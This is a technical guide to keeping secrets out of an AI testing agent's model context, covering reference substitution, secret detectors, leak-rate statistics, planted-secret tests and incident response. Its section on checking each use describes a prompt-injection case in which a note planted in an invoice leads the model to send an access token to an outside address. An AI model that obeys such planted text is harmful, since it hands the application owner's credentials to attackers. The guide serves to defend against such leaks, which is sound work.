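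## Replacing secrets with references before the model reads them

An agent sometimes has to use a secret that the harness withholds from the model. In the invoicing test, the agent creates an API key and should check that it works, and that it stops working once the accountant revokes it. The model can't make either check if the harness replaces the key with `[REDACTED]`. If the harness uses a reference such as `API_KEY_01` instead, the model can include that name in a later request, and the harness can supply the value.

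### From detection to restored value

The full procedure has seven steps. Belt built and tested all of them except the permission check in step 5, which Ridge Security describes.

1. A tool returns some text, and the harness searches it for secrets before adding it to the prompt.
2. The harness stores each secret in a table on the operator's machine.
3. It puts a reference in the text where the secret was.
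4. The model reads the text and may write the reference into its next tool call.
5. The harness checks whether the operator's rules allow this use of the secret.
6. If they do, the harness gives the real value to the tool and to nothing else.
7. The harness searches the tool's new output in the same way, because tools often repeat the secret they have just used.

With the new API key, this looks as follows:

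```
Tool returns:     New key: mock-key-7d20          <-- SECRET: API key
Model receives:   New key: API_KEY_01
Model requests:   GET https://staging.example/api/invoices
                  credential: API_KEY_01
Tool sends:       X-Api-Key: mock-key-7d20        <-- SECRET: restored for this request
```

The search for secrets has to run on hardware the operator trusts. A remote language model would recognise many secrets, but Ridge Security points out that the harness would first have to send it the unredacted text.

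Speed is rarely an obstacle to replacing secrets. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) timed four ways of removing names and addresses from short documents. The slowest took about 38 milliseconds, while a typical call to the model took 9,120 milliseconds.

### The seven secrets of the invoicing test

| Secret | How the harness recognises it | Reference | Permitted use |
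|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Known before the run | `PASSWORD_01` | Staging login form |
| Seed for one-time codes | Known before the run | `CODE_SEED_01` | None; the harness calculates the codes |
| Access token | `access_token` field in the login response | `ACCESS_TOKEN_01` | Login header of requests to the staging API |
| Refresh token | `refresh_token` field in the login response | `REFRESH_TOKEN_01` | Staging address that renews tokens |
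| Database connection string | Starts with `postgres://` | `DB_CONNECTION_01` | None; the agent may only report it |
| API key | "New key" field on the settings page | `API_KEY_01` | Key header of requests to the staging API |
| Webhook signing secret | `signing_secret` field in the export | `SIGNING_SECRET_01` | Signing invented notices to the staging copy |

The harness can enter the password and the seed in its table before the run starts. It can replace the other five only if it detects them. If the application's developers rename the `signing_secret` field, the harness may pass the signing secret to the model unchanged.

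### Choosing the form of a reference

A reference should show what type of secret it stands for, so that the model can tell a database password from an access token. The same secret should get the same reference throughout the run. If `API_KEY_01` appears on the settings page and again in an error message, the model can work out that the error message exposes the key, which it couldn't do if both places showed `[REDACTED]`.

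Yashwant and colleagues ignore capitalization when they compare values, so `ANDRE KOWALCZYK` and `Andre Kowalczyk` get the same placeholder. That works for names, but a harness should not do it for secrets, because two tokens that differ only in capitalization are different tokens.

Belt writes references in capitals with underscores, like the names of environment variables, on the theory that models copy such names accurately. The model copied them accurately in every run, though Belt didn't try another format. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) uses rare bracket characters instead, so that a placeholder can't be confused with text already in the document. The same confusion arises in a testing harness if a customer types `ACCESS_TOKEN_01` into an invoice note. Adding a random run identifier to each reference would make such collisions very unlikely.

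Numbered references can also be restored incorrectly. Belt's published code restores values by plain text replacement, in the order it created the references. If it replaces `HOST_1` first, it also replaces the beginning of `HOST_10`, and the tool gets a wrong address. References of equal length, such as `HOST_01` and `HOST_10`, avoid this.

The table of values needs as much protection as the credential store. Agyemang and colleagues keep theirs only in memory and discard it after each request. An agent may need a token forty steps after finding it, so a testing harness has to keep the table for the whole run. To resume a run after a crash, operators also have to save the table to disk. Belt suggests encrypting it and keeping the key in the operating system's secret store, but has not built this yet.

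### Checking each use

References don't prevent prompt injection by themselves. A note planted in an invoice can still get the model to write a request that sends `ACCESS_TOKEN_01` to an outside address, and a harness that restores every reference would send the attacker the real token.

The harness therefore needs a rule for each secret. The rule should specify the tool, the host and the exact place in the request where the secret can be used, such as the `Authorization` header. If the rule for `ACCESS_TOKEN_01` only restricted it to the staging copy's host, the model could save it there as the text of an invoice note, and everyone who can open the invoice could then read the token. The tool should also drop the token if the application redirects the request to another host.

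Ridge Security's example request has a separate `credential` field, which makes such a rule easy to enforce because the value's destination is always known. Belt's program replaces references with the real secrets anywhere in a command line. This suits penetration testers, who use many different tools, but a command can also print the secret, write it to a file or pass it to another program. The harness would have to analyze the whole command to rule that out.

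A secret that the agent discovers should have no permitted use until the operator adds one. An agent that finds another user's access token can report it straight away, but it may log in as that user only if the application's owner has agreed to that.

### Log masking in GitHub Actions

GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically, replaces secrets in its logs with asterisks. Its documentation shows how this kind of filter can fail. According to an older GitHub guide, the service looks for exact copies of each stored secret and for common encodings such as base64. The current guide, *Secrets*, states that masking "is not guaranteed" because a program can transform a secret in many ways. Masking also covers only the secrets that the current job uses.

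Several of GitHub's instructions apply directly to a testing harness:

- **Store each sensitive value separately.** GitHub's *Secrets reference* advises against structured data as secrets. If a team stores a whole JSON record as one secret and a program prints a single field from it, the log filter finds no match. GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* treats reading fields out of such a secret as an error with a severity of 9.0.
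- **Register derived values.** If a job uses a private key to create a login token, the filter doesn't know the token until the job registers it.
- **Register a value before printing it.** GitHub's *About workflow commands* describes a command, `add-mask`, that adds a value to the filter. The job has to run it before the value reaches the log.

The connection string in the invoicing test is structured data, so the harness should store both the full string and the password inside it, `mock-db-pw`, because a later error message may contain only the password. One-time codes are derived values, so the harness should register each code it types. It should remove the code when it expires, because a six-digit number could also be an invoice total.

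GitHub also documents a way to pass a secret between jobs using something close to a reference. The first job puts the value in a secret store and outputs only a handle. The next job uses the handle to retrieve the value and has to mask it again, because masks don't carry over between jobs.

GitHub's *Compromised runners* calls masking "not a true security boundary", since someone who controls a job can get around it by printing a secret in two pieces. In an agent-run test, the model may do the same by accident when it debugs a script.

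### Four ways to detect a secret

Belt's detector has four layers.

**Known values.** The harness searches for every value already in its table, including secrets that other layers have found. This catches all exact copies, however ordinary the secret looks, and is the only layer that needs no guesswork. Short or common passwords cause trouble, however. If the test password is `staging`, the model will read "the PASSWORD_01 server" and can easily guess the missing word.

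**Fixed formats.** Many services issue keys with a recognisable prefix or length. GitHub masks more than a dozen types of secret without being told their values, including database connection strings and JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a common format for access tokens. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) describes a scanner for web traffic with 134 rules of this kind and another 52 that also require the vendor's name nearby. An application's custom tokens often have no distinctive format.

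**Parsers for particular tools.** A parser finds a secret by where it appears in the output. Belt wrote one for a password-cracking program that prints each scrambled password, a colon and the recovered password. The parser takes whatever follows the colon, even if it looks like a normal word. In the invoicing test, parsers for the login response, the settings page and the configuration export would cover four of the seven secrets. Somebody has to write each parser, but even a small rule can catch many secrets. Agyemang and colleagues' general-purpose detector missed 79.8% of employee numbers, and adding a single pattern for `EMP-` plus digits reduced the miss rate to zero.

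**Randomness.** The last layer looks for strings that seem too random to be words. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i. Gorijala's scanner has a default threshold of 3.5. The cracked password in Belt's trial, `s3rvice`, has seven different characters, so its entropy is log₂ 7, or about 2.8. A string needs at least 12 different characters to reach the threshold, so no shorter password can reach it, however random. But the harmless file name `invoice-export-2026.csv` scores 3.9. *AssetHarvester* (2024) reports the same weakness in older secret scanners, which rejected low-entropy secrets that protected real systems.

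A small model on the operator's own machine can help sort the results. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a trained 8-billion-parameter model that separated real secrets from lookalikes with an F1 score of 0.985, where 1 would mean no errors. Patterns had already picked out all 3,000 test strings, so the result shows that such a model can discard false alarms but doesn't show whether it can find secrets the patterns missed.

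### How much detectors miss

Gorijala tested nine scanners on 198 values from the scripts of 56 live web applications. SecretSifter found 79.8% of them, and the next best scanner, TruffleHog, found 35.9%. Much of the gap came from 37 encrypted settings that no other scanner flagged. SecretSifter could decrypt them because the key was in the same script.

These figures probably overstate how well SecretSifter works. Gorijala wrote it, and all the applications belonged to one organisation whose kinds of secret Gorijala already knew. The 198 values also include 40 identifiers that aren't secret on their own. Even with that advantage, SecretSifter missed a fifth of the values.

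When Agyemang and colleagues tested redaction on 300 invented configuration files and code snippets containing passwords and keys, 16% of the sensitive values remained fully readable. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) had already reported low recall for GitHub's scanner, which found only 6% of the secrets, although 75% of its alerts were correct.

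### Encoded, split and truncated secrets

Suppose the access token `mock-a4e7d02` is already in the harness's table. A search for exact copies still misses it after small changes:

| What a program does to the token | What the harness receives |
|---|---|
| Encodes it in base64 | `bW9jay1hNGU3ZDAy` |
| Splits it over two lines | `mock-a4` and `e7d02` |
| Cuts off the end | `mock-a4e7d...` |

The harness can add common encodings of each secret to its table and remove line breaks before searching. It can also search for fragments, such as any eight consecutive characters of a stored token. Searching for shorter fragments catches more leaks but also matches some ordinary text. Missing a very short fragment does little harm unless the other pieces leak too, because six characters of a 40-character random token are almost useless to a thief. Belt lists encoded and truncated secrets among the unsolved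 problems and proposes a guard on commands that transform text.

The detection rule itself can also cut a secret short. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated sample credentials from a scanner's own rules and placed them in different surroundings, such as a web address or a configuration file. Across ten kinds of surroundings, the right rule fired more than 99.7% of the time. The rate fell to 52% when the credential ended in a hyphen.

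The cause was a marker in the rules that requires a word to end at that point. A hyphen doesn't count as part of a word, so the marker fails when a credential ends in a hyphen and the next character is, for example, a quotation mark. Two of the five affected rules then found nothing, and the other three usually matched the credential without its last character. Mishra calculates that one in 64 keys for SendGrid, an email service, would end in a hyphen and escape the scanner completely.

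In a harness that uses references, a shortened match leaks only the token's final hyphen to the model, but it also stores the token without that hyphen in the table. When the model uses the reference, the application rejects the incomplete token, and the agent may report a login fault that doesn't exist.

### Belt's experiments

Belt first tested detection on a text assembled from the published solution to a practice machine. The secrets in the text were two password hashes and the cracked password `s3rvice`.

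| Detector | Secrets caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| Patterns and a parser | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Patterns, a parser and a randomness measure | 3 of 3 | 1 |

Three secrets are far too few to estimate recall, because a detector that catches only 37% of secrets would still catch all three about 5% of the time. Belt also wrote the parser after seeing which secret the patterns had missed, then tested it on the same text. The experiment shows that a parser can catch a password that patterns can't, but not how often this will work elsewhere.

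Belt then gave the redacted text to a model and asked which credential granted administrator access and how to use it. The model chose the right credential and copied its reference exactly into the command it proposed.

In the most ambitious trial, an agent worked on a live practice machine for six turns. The program replaced the password and the names of computers, domains and user accounts with references. The agent explored the network and kept using references for things it had found. Three audits of the transcript found none of the values Belt had supplied, nothing shaped like an address or a secret, and none of the values in the table.

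These audits can miss the same secrets as the detector. If the agent had come across a password as plain as `s3rvice` and no parser had recognised it, the password would have been missing from the table and matched no pattern. Belt's account of the six turns mentions no newly discovered password, only computers, accounts and the like, and lists a longer run with discovered credentials as future work. All the trials used a single model provider.

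The provider could still tell from the references how many computers there were and which account connected to which computer. The description "Built-in account for guest access" also remained next to one reference, so the account's name was easy to guess.

### What 95% recall means over a whole run

A single missed secret is enough for a leak, so even a detector with 95% recall can be unreliable. If the detector finds each secret independently with probability r, it finds all n secrets with probability rⁿ. The invoicing test has five secrets that the harness doesn't know in advance, and a long penetration test might turn up 50.

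| Recall | Chance of catching all 5 | Chance of catching all 50 | Average number missed out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | under 0.01% | 10 |
| 95% | 77% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 0.05 |

Each distinct secret counts once, however often it appears. If the harness recognises an access token in the login response, it adds the token to its table and automatically catches the next 400 exact copies. If it misses the token there, the model reads it, and recognising a later copy doesn't undo that. The calculation excludes provided secrets because the harness knows them from the start.

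The assumption of independence is only a rough guide. In Mishra's comparison of three scanners, each scanner found either every sample of a credential type or none. Yashwant and colleagues saw something similar with personal data. Patterns caught 88.9% of the values, and all 100 misses were referees' names on CVs.

Suppose the 50 secrets consist of ten types with five secrets each, and the detector has a 95% chance of handling any given type. It then catches everything with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, compared with 8% if it detected each secret independently. But any failure exposes at least five secrets. An operator should ask for recall by type, because a detector with 95% average recall can still miss one type entirely. Missing a whole type is also easier to fix than scattered misses, because one new parser may be enough.

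### Tests that need the contents of a token

Some security tests depend on what is inside a token. A JWT, for example, contains readable fields with the user's role and the expiry time, followed by a signature that should prevent tampering. A tester wants to know whether the token expires, whether it contains more personal data than it needs, and whether the application checks the signature. The model can't learn any of this from a reference such as `ACCESS_TOKEN_01`.

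A tool on the operator's machine can read the token and report its properties:

```
ACCESS_TOKEN_01
  format:            JWT
  signing method:    HS256
  lifetime:          3600 seconds
  role:              accountant
  other fields:      email (value withheld)
  signature:         valid
```

The tool can also run fixed experiments. For example, it might change the role to `administrator` without re-signing the token, send the altered token to the staging copy and return the status code. To check whether tokens are predictable, it can log in a thousand times and report how many were identical or increased in a regular pattern.

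These tools, like the harness's other special operations, miss faults that nobody foresaw, such as a customer number hidden in an encoded field. If a test is mainly about how an application creates its tokens, it may be better to use tokens from a disposable account and let the model see them.

### When the leaked secret is the finding

The model can report an exposed secret without seeing its value. A sentence such as "The search page returns `DB_CONNECTION_01` when the query contains a quotation mark" is enough for a developer to reproduce the fault. A person with access to the table that maps references to secrets can look up the value if necessary. The harness should leave the reference in the finished report, because restoring the value would copy the secret into the bug tracker.

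Replacing secrets with references makes it harder for the model to judge how serious a finding is. A string that looks like an API key may be live, expired or an example from the documentation. A human tester might recognise `your-key-here` as an example, but a model that sees only `API_KEY_02` can't. The harness can compare the original value with a list of common examples. If the owner has approved it, the harness can also try the key on a harmless request and report whether it was accepted. Without such a check, the agent should describe the string as a possible key.

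### When references mislead the agent

In testing, false positives in redaction can lead the model to report bugs that don't exist. If the detector mistakes an invoice number for a key, the model will see `API_KEY_03` on the invoice page and may report a serious leak. References can also change the result of an ordinary check. A model testing a 20-character limit may count the ten characters of `API_KEY_01`, while the harness enters a 40-character key.

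Belt's rule is to redact when in doubt, because the operator can restore lost context but can't take back a leaked secret. That is reasonable for a penetration test on a live network, but in a test for ordinary bugs, a harness that hides too much will waste developers' time, and they may switch it off.

Agyemang and colleagues measured how redaction affects answers to single prompts. A small local model answered each prompt with and without redaction, and a judge model preferred the unredacted version in 75% to 80% of cases. The researchers call the loss of quality modest, but they measured only how often the judge preferred the unredacted answer, not how much better it was. The samples were also small, with at most 50 prompts, and none involved an agent working through a test. Belt's agent coped well, perhaps because exploring a network depends more on which account belongs to which computer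 than on their names.

The harness can prevent some errors by telling the model what a reference is and giving its length and the layer that detected it. A reference from a login-response parser is almost certainly a real token, but one from the randomness measure may well be an invoice number, so the model should ask for a local check before it reports a leak.

### Accepting exposure of short-lived test accounts

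Replacing secrets takes work, and some teams could reasonably skip most of it. If the staging copy contains only invented invoices, the test account has no other use, and the team deletes everything after the run, a leaked password is worth little. Without replacement, the model sees the application as it really is, nobody has to maintain parsers, and the team avoids the false confidence that an imperfect filter can create.

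GitHub takes a similar approach with its job tokens, each of which works only for one repository and expires when the job ends. However, GitHub warns that an attacker can automate the theft and use the token within a fraction of a second. Short lifetimes protect against someone who reads an old transcript, but not against a planted instruction that makes the agent send the token away during the test. The account's permissions determine how much harm an attacker can do in that time.

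This approach works only for secrets the team has made disposable. In the invoicing test, it covers the password, the seed, both tokens and the new API key. It covers the connection string and the signing secret only if the team creates new ones for each staging copy. It can't cover a secret that nobody knew was there, such as a live payment key that a developer copied into the staging settings by mistake. A security test should find that kind of fault.

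For everyday tests on a freshly built copy with invented data, a team can sensibly accept that the test accounts will be exposed, preferably with a simple filter that recognizes stray keys by their format. For a security test on a live system, or on a copy with real customer records, the secrets that matter most are the ones the team can't make disposable in advance.

### Running the model locally

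An operator can also run the model on its own machines, so that no provider receives anything. Agyemang and colleagues count zero leaks, by definition, for text that stays local. They used a model with 3 billion parameters to sort requests into those it would answer itself and those it would send to a remote model. It kept 94% of requests about simple personal documents, 75% about configuration files and 38% about program code. These figures don't measure the quality of its answers, and none of the requests was a multi-step web test.

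A team with enough hardware can run a much larger model and keep the whole test local. It then has to weigh the cost of the machines, and any loss of ability compared with the best remote models, against the work of maintaining a filter. A team can also have a local model read the raw pages and files, and a remote model plan the test from the local model's summaries. The summaries still need filtering, because the local model may copy a secret into them.

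Running the model locally keeps secrets from the provider but not from other readers, and it doesn't stop prompt injection. References with strict rules for their use help with both problems, wherever the model runs.

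## Testing each path with planted secrets

A planted secret is a unique, worthless value that the operator puts where a real secret might appear. If the harness sends that value to the model, the operator has found a path that can leak secrets, without risking a real account. The test needs a small application, a copy of every request to the model, and roughly a hundred short agent runs.

### Building the test application

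The application can be a stripped-down copy of the invoicing system. It needs a login, an invoice list, a search page that fails on a stray quotation mark, a settings page and an export button. It should run on an isolated machine with invented data.

The harness, by contrast, should be the real one. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a software-security nonprofit, advises testers to use the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as in production. It also advises sending test inputs through the real route, because pasting a value straight into a prompt skips the filters under test.

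| Channel | Where the plant sits | Task for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application response | API record of invoice 1042 | Check the invoice total |
| Tool output | Line printed by the script that creates invoices | Create an invoice and report its number |
| Screenshot | Pixels of a picture on the settings page | Check whether the picture covers the "Save" button |
| Downloaded file | `settings.json` inside a ZIP archive | Check that the export includes the invoice prefix |

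None of these tasks mentions secrets. Each asks for a harmless fact next to the planted secret, so a correct answer suggests that the agent reached that location. The text in the picture should not also be in the page's HTML, or a page snapshot could deliver the same value.

In each channel, the plant takes five forms:

- plain text in a labelled field
- base64
- split over two lines
- cut short, with the last four characters missing
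- inside an error message, as the password in a database connection string

The error message appears as an error page in the response, an exception in the tool's output, a picture of an error page in the screenshot, and a line in a log file in the archive. The operator adjusts the task to match, for example by having the agent search for an invoice number that contains a quotation mark.

Testing five forms of secret in each of four channels, with three repeats, takes 60 trials. For each trial, a short program generates a new random value of 24 letters and digits and records where it planted the value, so any copy found later can be traced to its source.

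A planted secret should have the same format as the application's real keys. If it contains a word such as "CANARY", the filter or the model may treat it differently from a real secret. The operator also shouldn't register these plants with the harness, because a search for known values would then catch them and the test wouldn't cover discovered secrets. A few extra plants should be unusual word pairs such as `walrusferry`, because detectors often miss passwords that look like words.

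### Recording the exact requests

The operator has to search each request for the planted secrets just before it goes to the model provider, after the harness has made its last change. Checking only the agent's final report can miss a leak because a model can read a secret without mentioning it.

In *AgentSecBench*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) placed a marker in a record that the user had no right to see and gave the record to two small models without any defence. The marker was in the model context in all 16 attack runs, but the models repeated it in only 3. Checking only the answers would therefore have missed the exposure in 13 runs.

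Questioning the model afterwards can also fail to show that a secret reached it. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) switched off each agent's tools after a task and asked a question aimed at the sensitive information. In 18.5% of the cases where GPT-5.1 had fetched information it didn't need, neither its answer nor its reply to the follow-up question revealed any of that information.

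Ordinary logs may leave out what the model received. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains how to export usage figures, events and optional traces from Claude Code, and LangWatch's documentation lists separate switches for recording prompts, tool requests, tool results and raw request bodies. A log that records only prompts would miss a secret in a tool result. LLM Interceptor's *Intercept and analyze LLM traffic from AI coding tools* describes a program that captures the traffic but masks API keys in its logs, so a search of those logs could miss a planted key that the model had received.

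Several tools record the full requests. MockServer's *Inspect AI Agent Traffic* describes a proxy that decrypts and logs everything an agent exchanges with the provider. Willison's *claude-trace* describes a tool that hooks into Claude Code's network functions and saves each request and response to a file.

A capture tool can also fail silently. ccglass's *Agent traffic inspector* warns that Claude Code and Codex ignore the usual proxy settings, so a proxy may record nothing, and an empty recording looks just like a clean test. To catch this, the operator can put a second random marker in the task instructions and discard any trial where it is missing from the recorded requests. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) uses planted markers partly for this purpose. Blocking every other route to the internet also helps, because a request that avoids the proxy then fails visibly.

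The recording has to include the input to every model in the system, such as one that summarises long histories or judges the result, and any files uploaded separately. If the provider runs a browser or another tool on its own servers, the output may reach the model without crossing the operator's network. The operator can't inspect that path and should list it as untested.

### Searching for altered copies

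A plain text search of the recorded requests will miss many copies. A more thorough search has six steps:

1. **Unpack the requests.** Undo the JSON escaping, decode images and attached files, and open any archives.
2. **Search for exact copies.** Look for all 60 values in every run, because a memory feature or cache can carry a plant from one run into another.
3. **Remove the separators.** Delete spaces, line breaks and punctuation from both the text and the plant, ignore capitalisation, and search again. This finds most split copies.
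4. **Search for encoded copies.** Try hexadecimal, percent-encoding and all three alignments of base64. Also decode any long base64 string and search the result.
5. **Search for fragments.** Look for any eight consecutive characters of a plant. This finds shortened copies, and halves that arrived in separate messages.
6. **Read the images.** Run OCR and a QR decoder, then have a person look.

The fragment search can find many leaks that a search for full values misses. In the configuration files and code snippets that Agyemang and colleagues tested, 16% of values stayed fully readable, and 31.8% survived either in full or in fragments of four or more characters.

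Four-character fragments, however, are too short to search for in agent traffic. A million characters of random text, such as an encoded image, would contain about one accidental match with some four-character fragment of a 24-character planted secret. With eight-character fragments, accidental matches practically disappear. The operator should decide before the first run how long a fragment must be to count as a leak.

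When searching images, the check has to allow for reading errors. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a piece of text as found if 90% of its characters match, which would mean 22 of the 24 characters in a plant. The paper also tests how well eight vision models find private information in screenshots of agents at work. On average, the models found 52.9% of the items on Android and 13.5% on desktop computers. The scoring was strict, since a model also had to mark each item's position accurately, but the results are a good reason not to rely on a model for this check. A person can look at every image, since there are only 15 screenshot trials.

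The operator should search the model's replies too. A model can't guess a random 24-character value, so if a planted secret appears in a reply but in none of the requests, either the recording is incomplete or the search failed to find the secret.

### Control runs

A clean trial shows that the filter worked only if the plant would have reached the model without it. The agent may not have opened the page, or a tool may have cut off the line that contained the plant. The operator should therefore run each of the 20 combinations once with the filter off, also turning off any harness protections that quarantine downloads or hide images, and leave everything else unchanged. Every plant should appear in a recorded request. If one doesn't, the operator must repair the task before counting any trials of that combination. These runs should use only the isolated test application, because any real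 secret within reach would also go to the provider.

A harness can also prevent leaks by blocking so much that the agent can't complete its tasks. To test for this, the operator gives the agent a task that needs a secret, such as checking that a new API key works and stops working once revoked. The application's log should show the real key in requests made before and after the revocation, while the recorded model requests should contain only the placeholder `API_KEY_01`. Comparing ten runs with the filter on and ten with it off gives a rough idea of how much the protection hinders the agent.

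OWASP AI Exchange also recommends testing harmless inputs. In the invoicing application, the operator can run everyday tasks on pages without planted secrets and count how many invoice numbers and file names the filter hides by mistake.

### What 60 clean trials show

Suppose the controls work and no plant reaches the model in any of the 60 trials. If every trial has the same probability p of a leak and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

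p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The same formula gives much weaker bounds for parts of the grid:

| Part of the grid | Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations together | 60 | 4.9% |
| One channel, such as screenshots | 15 | 18% |
| One form, such as base64 | 12 | 22% |
| One combination, such as base64 in screenshots | 3 | 63% |

A combination that leaks half the time would still pass all three of its trials in one case out of eight.

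Even the 4.9% bound assumes that the 60 trials are independent and randomly sampled, which they probably aren't. A filter with fixed rules treats the same kind of input the same way each time, so the three repeats mainly test whether the agent behaves differently. If the repeats add no information, the operator has 20 independent trials instead of 60, and the bound rises to about 14%. The operator also chose the 20 combinations rather than sampling them at random from the secrets that a real application will produce.

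The operator can claim only that no copy of a planted secret turned up in the recorded requests in 60 trials of these 20 combinations, with these software versions. The result doesn't show that fewer than 5% of real secrets leak, or that screenshots are safe.

Getting the bound for a single combination below 5% takes 59 clean trials, or 1,180 across the whole grid. It makes more sense to focus extra trials on the combinations where a leak would do the most harm, and to change the page layout, file type or font each time, because the operator learns little about a fixed filter from exact repeats.

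Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how often a limited audit misses a real leak. They tried all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set on models that had learned planted secrets in training, and found 30 cases in which at least one prompt made the model reveal the secret. An auditor who tried only 256 randomly chosen prompts would have found nothing in about 41% of those cases. That percentage doesn't carry over to secrets that arrive through tools, but a small test there can also miss an open path by not trying the input that exposes it.

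### Finding where a leak began

If a plant does reach the model, the operator should start with the earliest request that contains it, since later requests mostly repeat the history. The next step is to follow the value back through the system. For a plant in the configuration export, the combined logs might look like this:

```
Trial 47: downloaded file, plain text
14:02:11  application       sends config-export.zip
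14:02:11  response filter   no match in compressed file
14:02:19  file reader       returns the plant           <-- first readable copy
14:02:19  text filter       no record of this text
14:02:20  model request 9   contains the plant          <-- LEAK
```

The text filter never received the file reader's output, so better detection rules wouldn't help. The operator has to route that output through the filter.

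If the text filter received the planted secret and let it through, the filter needs a new parser or support for another encoding. If the filter replaced the secret correctly but a readable copy reached the model ten steps later, another component, such as a cache or a retry mechanism, had probably stored the original text.

*AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to trace privacy violations through an office assistant's work. Most began in the user's instructions or in a tool's response, and few began in the final message. An operator should therefore also check the task description for pasted passwords.

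A log this detailed is safe only because the plants are worthless. On a real system, it would itself be a collection of secrets.

### When a real secret reaches the model

The documentation for sproxy, a proxy that replaces placeholders with real secrets, advises users to treat any secret in the conversation context as compromised. The operator should act on that assumption before finding out how the secret got there:

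1. **Stop the run and revoke the secret.** The operator replaces the API key, database password or signing secret at its source. Revocation comes before deletion because nobody can be sure of having deleted every copy.
2. **End open sessions.** Changing a password doesn't necessarily log out someone who is already in, and a database may keep existing connections open. Some applications accept a JWT until it expires without checking whether anyone has revoked it. In that case, the operator may have to replace the key that signs the tokens, which logs everyone out.
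3. **Find every copy.** The search covers transcripts, summaries, agent memory, caches, traces, bug reports and the histories of other agents, and it should use the same methods as the planted test. The operator can ask the provider to delete its copy but usually can't check that it has done so.
4. **Look for misuse.** The application's logs should show where the secret was used between its first exposure and its revocation. As the Okta case showed, investigators have to check every type of access, not only the usual one.
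5. **Fix the path and test it again.** A new plant goes in exactly the same place and form. The operator first confirms that the old version leaks it, then that the repaired version doesn't, and finally reruns the whole grid in case the repair has opened another path.

The incident report should identify the secret by a reference or its location, not its value. A hash of the value is not always a safe substitute, because an attacker can hash guesses at a short password and look for a match.

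### When to repeat the test

A clean result applies only to the combination of software tested. An updated browser tool may add field values to its snapshots or attach console messages to its replies. A new model may open log files that the old one ignored, or decode a string unprompted. Renaming a field in the application can also break a parser.

The operator should repeat the test after any update to the model, harness, filter, tools or browser, and after adding a new file type or login method. Running each of the 20 combinations once is a reasonable check for small updates, but the operator should run the full grid before a major release. The operator shouldn't add clean trials from an old version to those from a new one, since the leak rate may have changed.

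The way tests run can affect the result. Feng and Stiller compared sending prompts in batches with sending them one at a time, and in one of 48 cases the two methods gave different results for whether a model leaked. Tests should therefore run the way the real system does.

### What published benchmarks leave out

Recent benchmarks show that agents take in much more sensitive information than their answers reveal, but these benchmarks don't replace a test of the operator's own harness.

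PrivacyPeek comes closest to measuring what enters the model's context. Zhang and colleagues gave ten agents 1,182 tasks and compared each tool result with a list of information that the task didn't require. The share of tasks in which an agent received at least one listed item ranged from 6.8% (Llama-3.2-3B) to 52% (Claude Sonnet 4). An instruction to avoid unnecessary data lowered the rate for all five models that received it, but by less than half. The benchmark covers database records and office documents, not screenshots, and tests for personal data rather than access tokens. Its agents had no filter between the tools and the model.

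Ngong and colleagues checked every stage of 62 office tasks. Depending on the model, they found inappropriate information at some stage in 82% to 94% of tasks, but in only 24% to 40% of final outputs. They used a model to judge what was inappropriate, and simple keyword matching found far fewer violations. Keyword matching is more reliable for planted secrets, because a random string can't be paraphrased, although a program can encode it.

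AgentLeak covers systems with several agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues found sensitive information in the final output of 27.2% of runs. When they also counted the agents' messages and shared memory, the figure rose to 68.9%. Checking only the final outputs would therefore have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked. AgentLeak can also record tool results, logs and files, but its large-scale figures exclude them.

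Other benchmarks measure what agents disclose. *AGENTDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gave web agents both screenshots and page descriptions but checked only the agents' actions, so an agent that reads an API key but never types it gets a perfect privacy score. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tests whether disclosures during multi-step tasks comply with privacy policies, and CredLeakBench counts only secrets sent to the wrong destination.

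Ridge Security lists a dozen benchmarks and argues that none of them tests the complete chain, from withholding a secret to using it by reference. The company sells a product built around that chain, but the benchmarks described here support its point, because none of them combines a credential store, screenshots, downloaded archives and the later use of a hidden secret in one test.

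## Questions to ask about a testing system, and how to read the answers

A company that lets a supplier's agents test its invoicing application will probably ask, "Does the model see our password?" The supplier can truthfully say no even if the model reads every access token the application issues.

The question covers at most two of the seven secrets in the invoicing test: the password and, if the supplier counts it as part of the login, the seed for one-time codes. It leaves out the access token, the refresh token and everything the agent finds later. The supplier could also evade the question by reading its terms narrowly. "The model" might mean only the one that plans the test, not a second model that summarises long files. "Our password" might exclude the password of a new account that the agent registers during the test.

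A better opening question is "Which secrets do you send to any model during a run, and how do you know?" The ten questions below split it into parts that a supplier can answer one at a time. They apply equally well to a system a company built itself.

### Ten questions

The answers in the table are invented examples.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
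| 1. What does the model receive after a login? | "The vault fills in the password." | "The name of a session. Our software keeps the cookie and both tokens." | The full model request that followed a login |
| 2. How do you handle secrets that the application creates or the agent finds? | "We mask all credentials." | "We have parsers for known fields and patterns for the rest. These are the types we miss." | Recall for each type of secret, and the samples behind it |
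| 3. What happens to error pages, exceptions and retries? | "We filter tool output." | "Errors pass through the same filter as results, and retries reuse the filtered text." | Model requests after a forced error and a retry |
| 4. Can an image carry a secret to a model? | "Password fields show dots." | "We cover known elements and run OCR. If either step fails, we withhold the image." | Every image sent during a test of a page that displays a new key |
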